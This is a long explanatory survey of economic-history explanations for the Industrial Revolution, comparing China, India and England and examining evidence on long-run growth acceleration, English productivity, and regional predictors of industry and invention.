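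The timing is a problem for the trap, because China's land was hardly filling up when progress stopped. On Broadberry and Zhai's figures, farmland per person fell by only about 5 percent between 1120 and 1620, the centuries in which the growth of the Song period disappeared. The trap may explain why eighteenth-century China had no use for a spinning jenny, but something else must explain why China had stopped advancing by 1400.

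### Lin: from trial and error to science

The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that for most of history, inventions came from experience, when a farmer or smith happened to do something differently and noticed that it worked better. In his account, China led because it had the most farmers and smiths, and so made the most chance discoveries. Once Europeans began to invent by experiment, guided by science, having many ordinary workers was no longer a decisive advantage.

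If one person in a million stumbled on an improvement each year, China in 1750 would have made 260 discoveries a year and England 6. If England also had full-time experimenters who each found something useful every 20 years, about 5,100 of them would close the gap. That is fewer than one English person in a thousand.

Lin therefore explains China's early technological lead by scale, but he blames the Chinese state for the country's later failure to industrialize first. The state ruled a unified empire with one official ideology, and it recruited administrators through examinations in the Confucian classics. An ambitious young man could spend decades memorizing these texts and had little reason to study mathematics or run experiments.

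The examinations predate the Song inventions, so they did not prevent progress in general. Lin can reply that they began to hinder progress only when it came to depend on scholars rather than craftsmen, who never sat them. Broadberry and Zhai's evidence is consistent with this. They used lists of famous scientists, including 850 in China between 980 and 1840, and found that the number grew much faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century. Different researchers compiled the two lists, so only the trends are comparable, and fame is a crude measure of scientific work.

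Lin's argument that a shortage of scientists held China back is weakest for the first machines of the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny required no science that a Chinese carpenter lacked. The shortage would have mattered more in the age of steam and chemicals. The argument also cannot explain why trial and error produced so little after 1400, even though more people were trying than ever before.

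### Clans and corporations

In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), the economists Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini trace the divergence to how people cooperated outside the state. Medieval families everywhere needed help with schooling, poor relief and settling disputes. In China they increasingly got it from clans, whose members shared an ancestor. In western Europe the Catholic Church had weakened such groups by forbidding marriage between relatives, so people formed what the book calls corporations. These associations of mostly unrelated people, such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns, operated under written rules.

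A review in Asian Review of Books describes how clans hindered invention. Clan schools prepared boys for the state examinations, while European universities chose their own subjects. Clans settled business disputes internally, so China had less need for the civil law that lets strangers trust one another. Junior members deferred to their elders, and a labor-saving machine was harder to introduce if it would put cousins out of work. The first Ming emperor strengthened this system when he killed much of his bureaucracy and left local administration to village elders.

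In this theory, scale matters less where people cooperate through clans, because clans limit how many people can work together. A man who trusts only the thousand members of his clan gains no new partners if the empire has 400 million people instead of 100 million. A corporation, by contrast, can admit anyone who accepts its rules. Similarly, in De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr's model of apprenticeship, clan members keep learning the same craft methods from one another.

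In his review, Gaddo (2026) calls the book a major contribution but finds the end hurried. He thinks it explains too briefly how modern China has grown extremely fast, perhaps by adapting its older kin networks. He also finds the title misleading, since only one of the two paths led to early and sustained prosperity. The other review, also favorable, points out that none of the three economists specializes in China.

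Timing is a more serious problem for the book, which places the decisive split in the Middle Ages even though the Yangzi Delta kept pace with the leading parts of Europe until about 1700. If clans held China back, they must have done so very slowly, or only once progress came to depend on cooperation among strangers. Differences within Europe are harder to explain. Italy had some of the earliest universities and self-governing cities, yet Broadberry and Zhai find no lasting growth in income per person in Italy, Spain or anywhere else in Europe outside the north-west between 1300 and 1800. Such corporations may have been necessary for an industrial revolution, but most places that had them did not start one.

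### India's cotton industry

India provides a second test of explanations scholars devised for China. It had no examination system like China's, and no government ruled the whole subcontinent for long, so neither of Lin's obstacles applies. It did have the world's leading cotton industry, and Macmillan's table shows what happened to it.

| Year | Cloth made for Indian buyers (million yards) | Cloth imported from Britain (million yards) | Pieces exported to Britain each year |
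|---|---|---|---|
| 1751 | 1,598 | 0 | 632,000 |
| 1801 | 1,741 | 0 | 1,355,000 |
| 1821 | 1,704 | 20 | 542,000 |
| 1841 | 1,642 | 141 | 193,000 (early 1830s) |
| 1861 | 1,538 | 514 | no data |

India's exports to Britain doubled in the second half of the eighteenth century, then collapsed as British machine-made cloth took over. By 1861 British mills supplied about a quarter of the cloth that Indians bought. Broadberry and Gupta (2010), in *Indian GDP, 1600-1871*, find that India's total industrial output fell in the nineteenth century, not just industry's share of the economy. They call this strong deindustrialization, but consider it much less catastrophic than some historians have claimed.

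The production figures in the first column are rough estimates. Nobody counted the cloth that villagers wove, so researchers assumed that each Indian used about 8.4 square yards a year and subtracted imports. If people bought more cloth as it became cheaper, Indian weavers lost less business than the table implies.

### Parthasarathi's case for India

Deindustrialization came after the British inventions, so it cannot explain why Indians did not make them first. The historian Prasannan Parthasarathi argues that they had no need to. In 1998 he claimed that workers in eighteenth-century south India lived as well as workers in England. In a 2011 book he added that British manufacturers, unlike Indian ones, were short of wood and could not match Indian cotton cloth by hand. The shortage of wood led to the use of coal, and the competition from Indian cloth led to spinning machines. The British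 government helped by restricting imports of Indian cottons from 1700.

This account does not require Indians to have been less inventive or less rational than Europeans. Grimmer-Solem (2019) complains that theories rooted in colonial writing about the East still influence the whole debate, and gives Mokyr's work as an example.

The claim about wages has not held up well. Broadberry and colleagues report that wages in the richest parts of India and China, measured in the grain they could buy, were close to British and Dutch levels only until the end of the seventeenth century. The income estimates show a similar pattern, but they are not independent evidence, because Broadberry and Gupta's 2010 paper partly calculated farm output from wages, assuming that better-paid people eat more.

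Parthasarathi's explanation of why Britain mechanized spinning does not depend on British and Indian wages being equal. If Indian spinners earned less, British manufacturers had even more reason to mechanize. But the French also admired Indian cottons and banned them from 1686 to 1759, and they did not invent a spinning jenny. Competition from India can better explain why the British wanted to spin cotton by machine than why they succeeded.

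### Mughal decline and British rule

Indian income fell under both political unity and division. It dropped by about 9 percent between 1600 and 1700, when the Mughal Empire was at its largest, and by about 8 percent in the next fifty years, as the empire broke up. Some successor states were quite dynamic. Mysore, in the south, fired iron-cased rockets at the East India Company's troops, and the British then copied the design. Company forces conquered Mysore in 1799, so nobody can know what another century of rivalry would have produced.

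East India Company rule began in Bengal in 1757, too late to have started the decline in India's output per person. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* reports that output per person in both China and India fell for some 250 years before European powers were heavily involved. Colonial rule may still have made recovery harder, but it did not prevent all industry. Cotton mills using British-designed machines opened in Bombay in the 1850s, many of them under Indian owners.

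In an article reposted by DeLong (2026), Bishnupriya Gupta attributes Britain's lead to its large trading, banking, insurance and manufacturing sectors. These describe a richer economy more than they explain it, but they show that the difference went well beyond a few machines. The decline in India coincided with booming textile exports. Even at the peak of this trade around 1800, India sent Britain only about one piece of cloth for every 150 Indians, so a world-leading industry could prosper without enriching the country.

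### The connected-world reply

Defenders of the scale explanation can answer that China, India and Europe shared ideas and crops, so they are not independent tests of the theory. Paper, gunpowder and the compass traveled west from China. Europeans learned from Indian weavers how good cotton cloth could be, and American maize and sweet potatoes fed China's growing population. English inventors could build on discoveries made among hundreds of millions of people in Asia. On this view, Asia's population helps explain the Industrial Revolution, even though the factories appeared in Lancashire.

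The history of iron shows the limits of this reply. Chinese ironworkers smelted iron with coke in the eleventh century. Abraham Darby worked out the technique in Shropshire in 1709, apparently without knowing that anyone had used it before. If such a valuable technique failed to cross Eurasia in six hundred years, many others must have failed too. Techniques could spread just as slowly from Britain to China, which had few British-style machines a century after the spinning jenny was invented.

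Under the connected-world reply, the theory can still be tested against the growth of the world as a whole and by comparing regions that had no contact, such as Tasmania and the Americas, where Kremer found the predicted order. But China and India can no longer be used as evidence for or against it. A defender who counts Song China's inventions in the theory's favor must also count Qing China's stagnation against it.

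### Counting only people in contact

A more precise version of the reply counts only people who can learn from one another. Suppose four fifths of the ideas of the 144 million other Europeans reached England in 1750. An English inventor could draw on the ideas of about 121 million people (6 + 0.8 × 144). A Chinese inventor had 260 million compatriots, so he would have had less to draw on only if less than 47 percent of their ideas reached him.

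Ideas may have traveled poorly within China, but this is far from obvious. China had a common written language, a long tradition of printing, an excellent network of waterways and one government. But craft skills often stayed within kin groups, and scholars had little to do with artisans. Regional grain markets also became less connected under the Qing, according to research that Broadberry and Zhai cite, though grain prices are at best an indirect sign of how well ideas traveled.

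This reply makes the theory more testable, provided that researchers measure contact separately from invention. They could count letters, technical books, migrant craftsmen or the years a new tool took to spread from one province to the next. If Chinese ideas traveled as well as European ones, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But if a defender infers from how little the Chinese invented that they must have been isolated, no evidence could count against it. The reply is also a partial concession to institutional and cultural explanations. Clans, guilds, postal services and universities all affect who learns from whom, so the size of the relevant population would depend largely on institutions and culture.

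### Must a theory of world growth name the first country?

The last reply, Kremer's own, is that his theory covers the world as a whole and leaves differences between countries mainly to research productivity per person. This is logically sound, but it adds no new test and relies heavily on differences in research productivity. England had about 6 million of the world's roughly 800 million people in 1750. If it produced even a tenth of the world's new techniques, each English person was about 15 times as inventive as the average person elsewhere. A difference that large would matter more than several doublings of population.

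China is the hardest case for Kremer's assumption that such differences average out over thousands of years, because it held about a third of humanity in 1750 and its measured productivity had mostly been flat or falling for six centuries. If a third of the world's people can contribute so little for so long, growth might still accelerate, but population alone would not predict the timing well.

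## Was growth speeding up before the Industrial Revolution?

The scale explanation and its rivals disagree most clearly about the years before 1700. Everyone accepts that growth was faster in 1850 than in 1500, but Kremer's simple model implies that the growth rate had already been rising for thousands of years, in proportion to population. In the figures Kremer used, world population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth should therefore have been about 40 times as fast in AD 1 as in 10,000 BC, and two and a half times as fast in 1500 as in AD 1. If the Industrial Revolution was a phase change, as most of the rival accounts imply, earlier growth could have been steady, or erratic with no upward trend.

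### Guesswork in the early figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for evidence of this long acceleration and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The population estimate for AD 1 matters most, because a higher figure raises the calculated growth rate before that date and lowers it afterwards. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the low end of the Census Bureau's range for AD 1 implies that growth then sped up, while the high end implies that it slowed down.

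| | Growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 (% a year) | Growth from AD 1 to 1500 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimates (170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| High estimates (400 million in AD 1, 540 million in 1500) | 0.046 | 0.020 |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the idea of a continuous acceleration in an exchange with Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 are too uncertain to show faster growth after that date, but thought this removed only one piece of evidence. Growth still seemed slower before farming than after it, he argued, and it clearly sped up after 1500, when the records improve. Garfinkel replied that population figures for most of the world remain guesses well after 1500, and that part of the surge came from the one-time arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

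Garfinkel also fitted an equation in which the growth rate of population is proportional to P^b, where P is population. Growth is exponential if b is 0, and b is 1 in Kremer's simple model. Using estimates up to 1700, he found that b could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's simple model but includes both exponential growth and mild acceleration, such as the value of 1/6 that Kremer's general model gives when inventors duplicate much of one another's work. Kremer had estimated a comparable exponent of 1.22 using data up to 1960. Most of the evidence for a strong relationship between population and its growth rate therefore comes from the centuries whose rapid growth the theories are meant to explain.

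### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people leave more remains. The population series Garfinkel examined often show isolated bursts of growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1, at different times in different regions. The archaeologists usually link each burst to the start of intensive farming in that region. Garfinkel considers the best-grounded series weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth.

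Christiano objected that a random process with a tendency to accelerate would also produce bursts. An analyst who chooses the break after seeing the data can always fit one curve to the years before it and another to the years after. People who change how they live may also leave more datable objects even if their population doesn't grow. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

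### Roodman's model of a random history

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, modeled world output instead of population and built chance into the growth process. In simplified form, the equation in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is:

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s determines how fast it grows at a given size, and δ represents decay, such as the loss of knowledge. B plays the same role as Garfinkel's b. Because growth depends on the level of output, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Kremer's statistical method did not account for these lasting effects.

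Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, though the estimate varies with the data. At 0.55, doubling world output would raise its growth rate by about 46 percent if decay is ignored.

| Data | Estimate of B |
|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 |
| From 1 million BC, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 |
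| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 |
| Preferred data, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 |
| Preferred data, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 |

B is well above zero in every row, but all these series include the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The early output figures also rest partly on assumptions. Roodman set income at $400 a year in 10,000 BC and filled the gaps between Maddison's few early estimates by assuming that income and population rose and fell together. As a result, his estimate of average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, even though European wages surged that century after the Black Death.

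Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulations that start in 10,000 BC. But chance alters the date of takeoff so much that, out of 20 simulated example histories, one takes off by 3000 BC and others have not done so by AD 5000. A model that allows such a wide range of dates cannot explain why modern growth began when it did.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) applies a stricter test, using only data up to 1700 to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the model's simulations. It was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even when the model was given all the data available before each date. If the model were correct, three results in a row above the 90th percentile would occur among the 14 test dates only about 1 percent of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from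 the earlier pattern.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) describes a crude plot of world output against its doubling time, in which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. Both scales are logarithmic, however, so even a large departure can look small. Roodman's test is more informative because it shows how large a departure from trend would normally occur by chance.

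### Three growth modes or one acceleration?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes world output since two million BC as a combination of three kinds of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each new kind begins as a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the last.

For example, suppose farming produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while industry produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. At first, the whole economy grows by less than 0.1 percent a year. After 150 years, industry has almost caught up with farming, and the economy grows by more than 2 percent a year, even though neither sector's growth rate has changed.

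In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his theory can be tested against the distant past. It predicts that human capacity grew fairly smoothly throughout the forager era, apart from temporary disasters, but the data for that era are poor.

Christiano objected that a model of this kind can fit almost any history. Three growth rates and three starting levels make six adjustable parameters, even before adding any for randomness, while Roodman's model has four in total. Christiano also thought three exponentials were a poor fit to the data after 1500. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a neat sum of exponentials, especially since new methods spread unevenly around the world. Garfinkel was also suspicious of Kremer's model because it left out institutions, culture and sources of energy, although Roodman counts institutions and culture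 as part of technology.

Garfinkel also listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, from their fuels to their attitudes to commerce. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden break harder to explain, unless something caused all the changes at once. Garfinkel thought the changes had happened within the same few centuries, probably because some of them caused others. He claimed only that a phase change was at least comparably plausible to a noisy acceleration, not that it was much more likely.

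Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had often tested whether the exponent was 1, when the important question was whether it was above 0. Growth with an exponent of 0.55 is still hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

They also disagreed about what would refute the theory. Garfinkel said that, with perfect data, he would reject the long acceleration if the exponent for 5000 BC to 1700 were significantly below 0.5. By that standard, he could reject an acceleration that was real but mild. Roodman argued that a theory cannot fail a test unless it specifies how large random departures from it should be. His own model does this, and he accepts that it failed on the nineteenth century. He concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he knows of no simple equation that explains why episodes would occur.

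### A steady process with a sudden result

The economist Roger Koppl and several colleagues have proposed a model in which people make new goods by combining old ones. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. Ten tools form 45 pairs, while 100 tools form 4,950. In this model, a takeoff requires neither a reform nor a growing population.

In a simple version, new kinds of tools come only from pairs of existing ones. Suppose a society starts with 10 kinds of tools, and each possible pair has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of leading to a new kind.

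| Years since the start | Kinds of tools |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 19 |
| 9,000 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 187 |
| 10,500 | about 2,800 |

Growth was accelerating all along, but for most of that time too slowly for archaeologists to detect. That they haven't found an early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Someone who saw only the last few centuries would probably look for a special cause of the recent growth, even though the chance of a successful combination never changed.

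The model predicts an enormous acceleration since the Second World War, as do the other theories Kremer criticized in which technological progress speeds further progress. That acceleration did not happen, so the combinations must at some point have become harder to find or test.

### When English productivity began to rise

England offers better evidence than the world as a whole, because records of its wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues use them to separate productivity from the effects of plague. Their simplest equation is:

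log W = c + log A − α · log L

W is the real wage, A is total factor productivity, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. The exponent α measures how sharply wages fall as more people work the same land. To estimate it, the researchers treat the Black Death as a fall in population that had nothing to do with productivity. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level.

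They find that α is about 0.70, so halving the population would raise wages by 62 percent even if productivity stayed the same. Only a larger rise would indicate productivity growth. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, which means productivity had hardly changed. Wages and population then began to rise together.

The estimated growth rates depend on how much detail the model includes.

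| Version of the model | Before 1600 (% a decade) | From 1600 to about 1800 | Early nineteenth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The researchers prefer the last version, in which coal and steam engines reduced the economy's dependence on land, so extra workers no longer lowered wages as much. In this version, that change explains most of what the simpler versions count as a leap in productivity. On this evidence, escaping the limits of land was at least as important to the Industrial Revolution as a burst of general inventiveness.

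Allowing for longer working years does not change the date when growth began, but it raises the later growth rates to 3 and 6 percent a decade. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series.

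The date of 1600 is uncertain. The researchers assume that the growth rate changed once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810, so their method cannot distinguish a sudden start from a gradual one. In the simplest version, there is a 60 percent chance that the first change came before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680. 1600 is also the most likely date in the more detailed versions.

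### A weaker loop between technology and population

The English estimate of α also weakens the acceleration in Kremer's theory. If α is 0.70 rather than the one third he assumed, a 1 percent improvement in technology would eventually support only about 1.4 percent more people, not 3 percent. If each person adds a fixed amount to technology, doubling the population would then raise the population growth rate by 23 percent instead of 59 percent. If people heavily duplicated each other's efforts, growth would not accelerate at all. Land appears to have limited England's population more tightly than Kremer assumed, though England may not be typical of the world.

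A related problem concerns φ, the effect of existing knowledge on the search for more. Garfinkel warns that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if economists estimate φ from recent data. Roodman cites work on American research since 1930 that implies a φ of about −2.1, which eliminates the acceleration in Kremer's formula even if α is one third. However, modern research may be a poor guide to ancient farming, because ancient farmers had many simple improvements left to find.

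### What a start around 1600 means for each explanation

Bouscasse and colleagues cannot rule out the slow early growth that Kremer expected. World population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is within their margin of error for England. But a rise from 0.4 to 2 percent a decade is fivefold, while world population grew by only about half between 1200 and 1600. Scale alone therefore leaves most of the English acceleration unexplained, although the theory was never meant to predict a single country's growth.

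The institutional explanation fits the dates poorly if it depends on the Glorious Revolution. In the simplest version of the model, productivity grew by 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810. Neither the Civil War nor the revolution of 1688 produced an obvious jump. Acemoglu and colleagues' account fits better because they argue that trade enriched merchants before the merchants won limits on the king. London grew more than eightfold between 1520 and 1670, probably because of trade. Slower institutional changes, such as the end of serfdom and stronger land rights for small farmers, also came early enough to fit the dates.

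The timing of coal's growth also fits, since coal rose from about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 to half in 1700. Allen's theory requires growth in the seventeenth century, because that growth made British wages high enough to justify the later machines. His theory therefore explains the second stage better than the first.

The spread of printing after 1450 and the rise of literacy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries give some support to the cultural explanation. A general belief in progress is much harder to date. Europe's political division was too old to explain a start around 1600 by itself, but it allowed skilled craftsmen fleeing religious persecution on the Continent to settle in England during this period.

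## What predicted industry and invention from place to place within Europe

English productivity rose too gradually for its timing alone to identify the cause. Comparing counties and towns provides more cases and removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Lancashire and Wiltshire had the same king, Parliament, patent law and language, so none of these can explain why cotton mills spread through Lancashire but not Wiltshire.

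Researchers still have to separate causes from consequences, because a growing industry attracts skilled workers, money and people. Economists often deal with this by using an instrument, something that influences the suspected cause but should not affect the outcome in any other way. Ancient rock layers are an example, because they help determine where people can mine coal and formed long before industry existed.

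### Skilled mechanics and low wages in English counties

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares England's 41 counties. One of its main outcomes is the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. In the 2020 working paper, the supply of mechanics, farm wages in the 1760s and the size of the nearby market together account for about 70 percent of the variation.

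To estimate how many mechanics each county had in the 1790s, they used the 1851 census. They counted mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties, most of whom had begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s, and assigned them to the counties where they were born. They measured the market near county i as:

Mᵢ = Σ (populationⱼ × wageⱼ) / distanceᵢⱼ², summed over counties j

Customers therefore count for more if they are numerous, well paid and close.

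Textile mills might have created the demand for mechanics, so Kelly and colleagues used the fees watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780 as an instrument. Fees should have been low where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. The table shows how the textile share of male employment differed between otherwise similar counties.

| Difference between counties | Simple estimate | Estimate using apprenticeship fees |
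|---|---|---|
| 10% more mechanics, as a share of men | 22% higher | 35% higher |
| 10% higher farm wages | 48% lower | 39% lower |
| 10% larger nearby market | 7% higher | 5% higher (could be zero) |

Literacy, booksellers, banks and the number of lawyers, a rough measure of secure property rights, added little.

It makes sense that mechanics mattered for the machines that followed the spinning jenny. A village carpenter could build a jenny, but Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame needed precise metal rollers and gears. In 1799, insurers valued one textile mill's power equipment at £350 and its machinery, which they called "clockmaker's work", at £950. Gloucestershire led the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and lost its lead to West Yorkshire.

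The measure of skill has two weaknesses. The census records men's occupations in 1851, and some men may have become mechanics because textile mills had opened nearby. The apprenticeship fees come from the London watchmakers' guild, whose records miss about 80 percent of watchmakers in Lancashire, the most important textile county. Mechanical skill did not help predict employment in the metal industries, which depended more on coal and on long-established metalworking in the West Midlands.

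The result for wages contradicts a simple version of Allen's high-wage theory, in which mills should have opened where English workers were most expensive. Kelly and colleagues think it helps refute the whole theory. But Allen compares England with other countries, and a Lancashire laborer could earn less than one in Kent and still be expensive by French standards. High wages in the north resulted largely from industry. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose 80 to 90 percent in the industrializing counties and only 15 to 25 percent in the farming counties, while prices rose about 50 percent.

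### Coal and the growth of cities

Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, studied the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They tested whether cities near coalfields began to grow faster once people had steam engines and could smelt iron with coke. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(populationᵢₜ) = cityᵢ + dateₜ + γ · log(coalᵢ) · afterₜ + other factors

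The city term absorbs each city's permanent advantages, and the date term absorbs growth common to all cities. "Coal" is higher for cities closer to a coalfield. "After" is 0 before the chosen starting date and 1 from then on, so the coefficient γ measures how much more coal mattered after that date. The other factors include access to the Atlantic, suitability for growing potatoes, and each city's country at the time. Fernihough and O'Rourke used Carboniferous rock layers, which often contain coal, as an instrument.

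Being near coal made no clear difference to city growth before 1750 but a substantial one afterwards, and the effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom. The published version (2021) finds the same pattern. This is strong evidence that coal influenced where cities grew, even within the same country.

The working paper also attributes about 60 percent of European urban growth between 1750 and 1900 to the new uses of coal, but that figure is much less secure. Fernihough and O'Rourke measured a city's access to coal as 10,000 divided by its distance in kilometers from the nearest coalfield. They then removed the whole effect of coal, which amounts to moving every city 10,000 kilometers away from it. A shorter distance would have given a lower figure. The calculation also counts people who moved to a coal city from elsewhere as additional growth for Europe.

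Gregory Clark and David Jacks reached almost the opposite conclusion. They estimated that replacing Britain's coal with imported timber would have cost no more than 4 percent of national income, even in the 1860s. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes their findings as admittedly speculative. Both results could be partly right, because even a modest saving on fuel can determine where people build factories they would have built anyway.

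Kelly and colleagues found that proximity to coal did not help predict textile employment once they accounted for skill. In 1800, water still supplied about 70 percent of Britain's industrial power and coal only about 20 percent. But coal also heated the forges where metalworkers learned their trade, and counties 10 percent farther from coal had about 4 percent fewer mechanics. Holding skill constant therefore leaves out part of coal's influence. Coal probably helped the early textile industry mainly by increasing the supply of skilled metalworkers, and helped later industries more directly.

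### Educated elites in French towns

Literacy predicted neither textile employment in England nor the growth of French cities. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) looked instead for the small, highly educated group to which Mokyr gives much of the credit. They counted subscribers per capita in each city to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French collection of scientific and technical knowledge.

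Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster after France began to industrialize. They also did better on other measures of development, including soldiers' heights, disposable income and industrial activity. More literate places were more developed at any given time, but they did not grow faster.

To find out why, Squicciarini and Voigtländer combined British patent records with a survey of French firms from the 1840s. They concluded that advanced knowledge raised productivity in industries with innovative technology. This makes it less likely that the subscriptions were merely a sign of a town's wealth, since wealth alone should have helped traditional industries too.

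The French and English results both favor Mokyr's view that an exceptional minority mattered more than average schooling. The minority in the French results is readers of the *Encyclopédie*, while in the English results it is mechanics trained by apprenticeship, who might never have read it. In England, the number of booksellers per person had no clear effect. France may have needed more readers because its manufacturers were adopting machines from abroad, but neither study tests this.

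The number of subscribers per person measures the makeup of a city's population, not its size. A city of 10,000 with 20 subscribers has the same score as a city of 100,000 with 200. So the French result shows that populations of the same size could have different prospects, but it does not show that larger populations had no advantage.

### Local self-government and imposed reform

In a preliminary paper, *Inclusive Institutions and Economic Development*, Curci and Rosenberg (2022) find that English towns with stronger rights and more self-government lagged behind in industry, the reverse of what we would expect if good institutions encourage it. They studied 555 boroughs, towns that could own property and sue as if they were a single person. Boroughs that belonged to the king were more likely to win the right to regulate their own markets and taxes, and many later sent members to Parliament.

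These royal boroughs were successful trading towns in the Middle Ages, and they had more markets and fairs in 1600. But from about 1720 they were slower to adopt steam engines. By 1838, parishes near royal boroughs had less textile industry than those near other boroughs, even within the same county.

| Textile industry in 1838 | Average parish | Difference near a royal borough |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | 2.4 | 1.6 fewer |
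| Workers | 515 | 198 fewer |
| Horsepower | 87 | 49 less |

Curci and Rosenberg argue that elections and self-government gave workers experience in organizing, which helped them resist machines. Royal boroughs had more attacks on machinery, and those that gave more people the vote adopted less new technology. But old trading towns may have had higher wages, and high wages kept textile mills out of other parts of England. Royal boroughs were also 46 percentage points more likely to have had a guild by 1450, so the obstacle may have been the privileges of established trades rather than broad participation in politics.

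After the French Revolution, French armies occupied several regions of Germany, introduced French civil law and abolished guilds and serfdom. In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (2023), Alexander Donges, Jean-Marie Meier and Rui Silva used the timing and location of the occupation as an instrument for the quality of institutions in German counties. In the German Empire, founded in 1871, the counties occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per person as those the French had never occupied.

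This is some of the best evidence that institutions affect invention, because the French army did not choose its route based on where invention was likely. But the regions it occupied longest lay near France and Belgium, and some had coal, so the result depends on separating the effect of French law from these advantages. We also can't tell from patents per person whether a larger population would have helped.

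The German and English findings are compatible if the power to obstruct mattered most. In Germany, the French took away the guilds' power to keep competitors out, while English boroughs had given local groups a way to defend their position. This interpretation fits the argument that Parliament helped industry by overriding local rights better than it fits the idea that stronger rights and wider participation always encourage growth.

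### Did population size predict anything?

A large population nearby helped the English textile industry somewhat by providing customers. The estimated effect of market size was much smaller than that of skill or wages, and it became too imprecise to distinguish from zero when Kelly and colleagues also accounted for literacy, banks and other local conditions. Population per acre of farmland in 1700 had no clear direct effect on textiles, but it did predict skill. Counties with 10 percent more people per acre had about 6 to 8 percent more mechanics, perhaps because people with little land had more reason to learn a craft.

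Places with large populations in the distant past did not have a lasting advantage. Curci and Rosenberg found that the places with the most people in 1086 grew least by 1831. Errors in the medieval records exaggerate this pattern, because overstating a place's early population makes its later growth look slower. Later, people followed industry. Between 1761 and 1831, Lancashire's population more than quadrupled, while the population of the farming counties in the south and east grew by only a quarter to a third.

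Patents provide a more direct test of whether more people meant more invention. Gragnolati and Nuvolari (2023), in *Innovation, localized externalities, and the British Industrial Revolution, 1700–1850*, recorded which of 85 British counties the holders of 12,021 patents lived in. Unpatented inventions shown at the London world's fair of 1851 came from nearly the same places, so the high cost of a patent probably did not distort the geographic pattern much.

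In their model, the probability that the next inventor will live in county l is:

pₗ = (aₗ + b · nₗ) / (A + b · N)

Here aₗ is the county's own attractiveness, which depends on its population, industry, coal and other conditions, and nₗ is the number of inventors already there. A and N are the national totals of aₗ and nₗ. b measures how strongly existing inventors attract new ones. If two counties each have an attractiveness of 10, b is 1, and only one county has inventors, 10 of them, the next inventor is twice as likely to appear there as in the other county.

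The table shows the approximate percentage by which a 1 percent increase in population or in the number of inventors raised a county's attractiveness to inventors.

| Period | Population, ignoring clustering | Population, allowing for clustering | Inventors already in the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| 1751–1775 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 1776–1800 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
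| 1801–1825 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1826–1850 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

The figures in the first column are mostly close to 1, as they would be if everyone in Britain had been equally likely to invent something. The number of inventors in a county was roughly proportional to its population. But from 1751 onward, the version with clustering fits the data better, and in that version population matters less and less while the presence of other inventors matters more.

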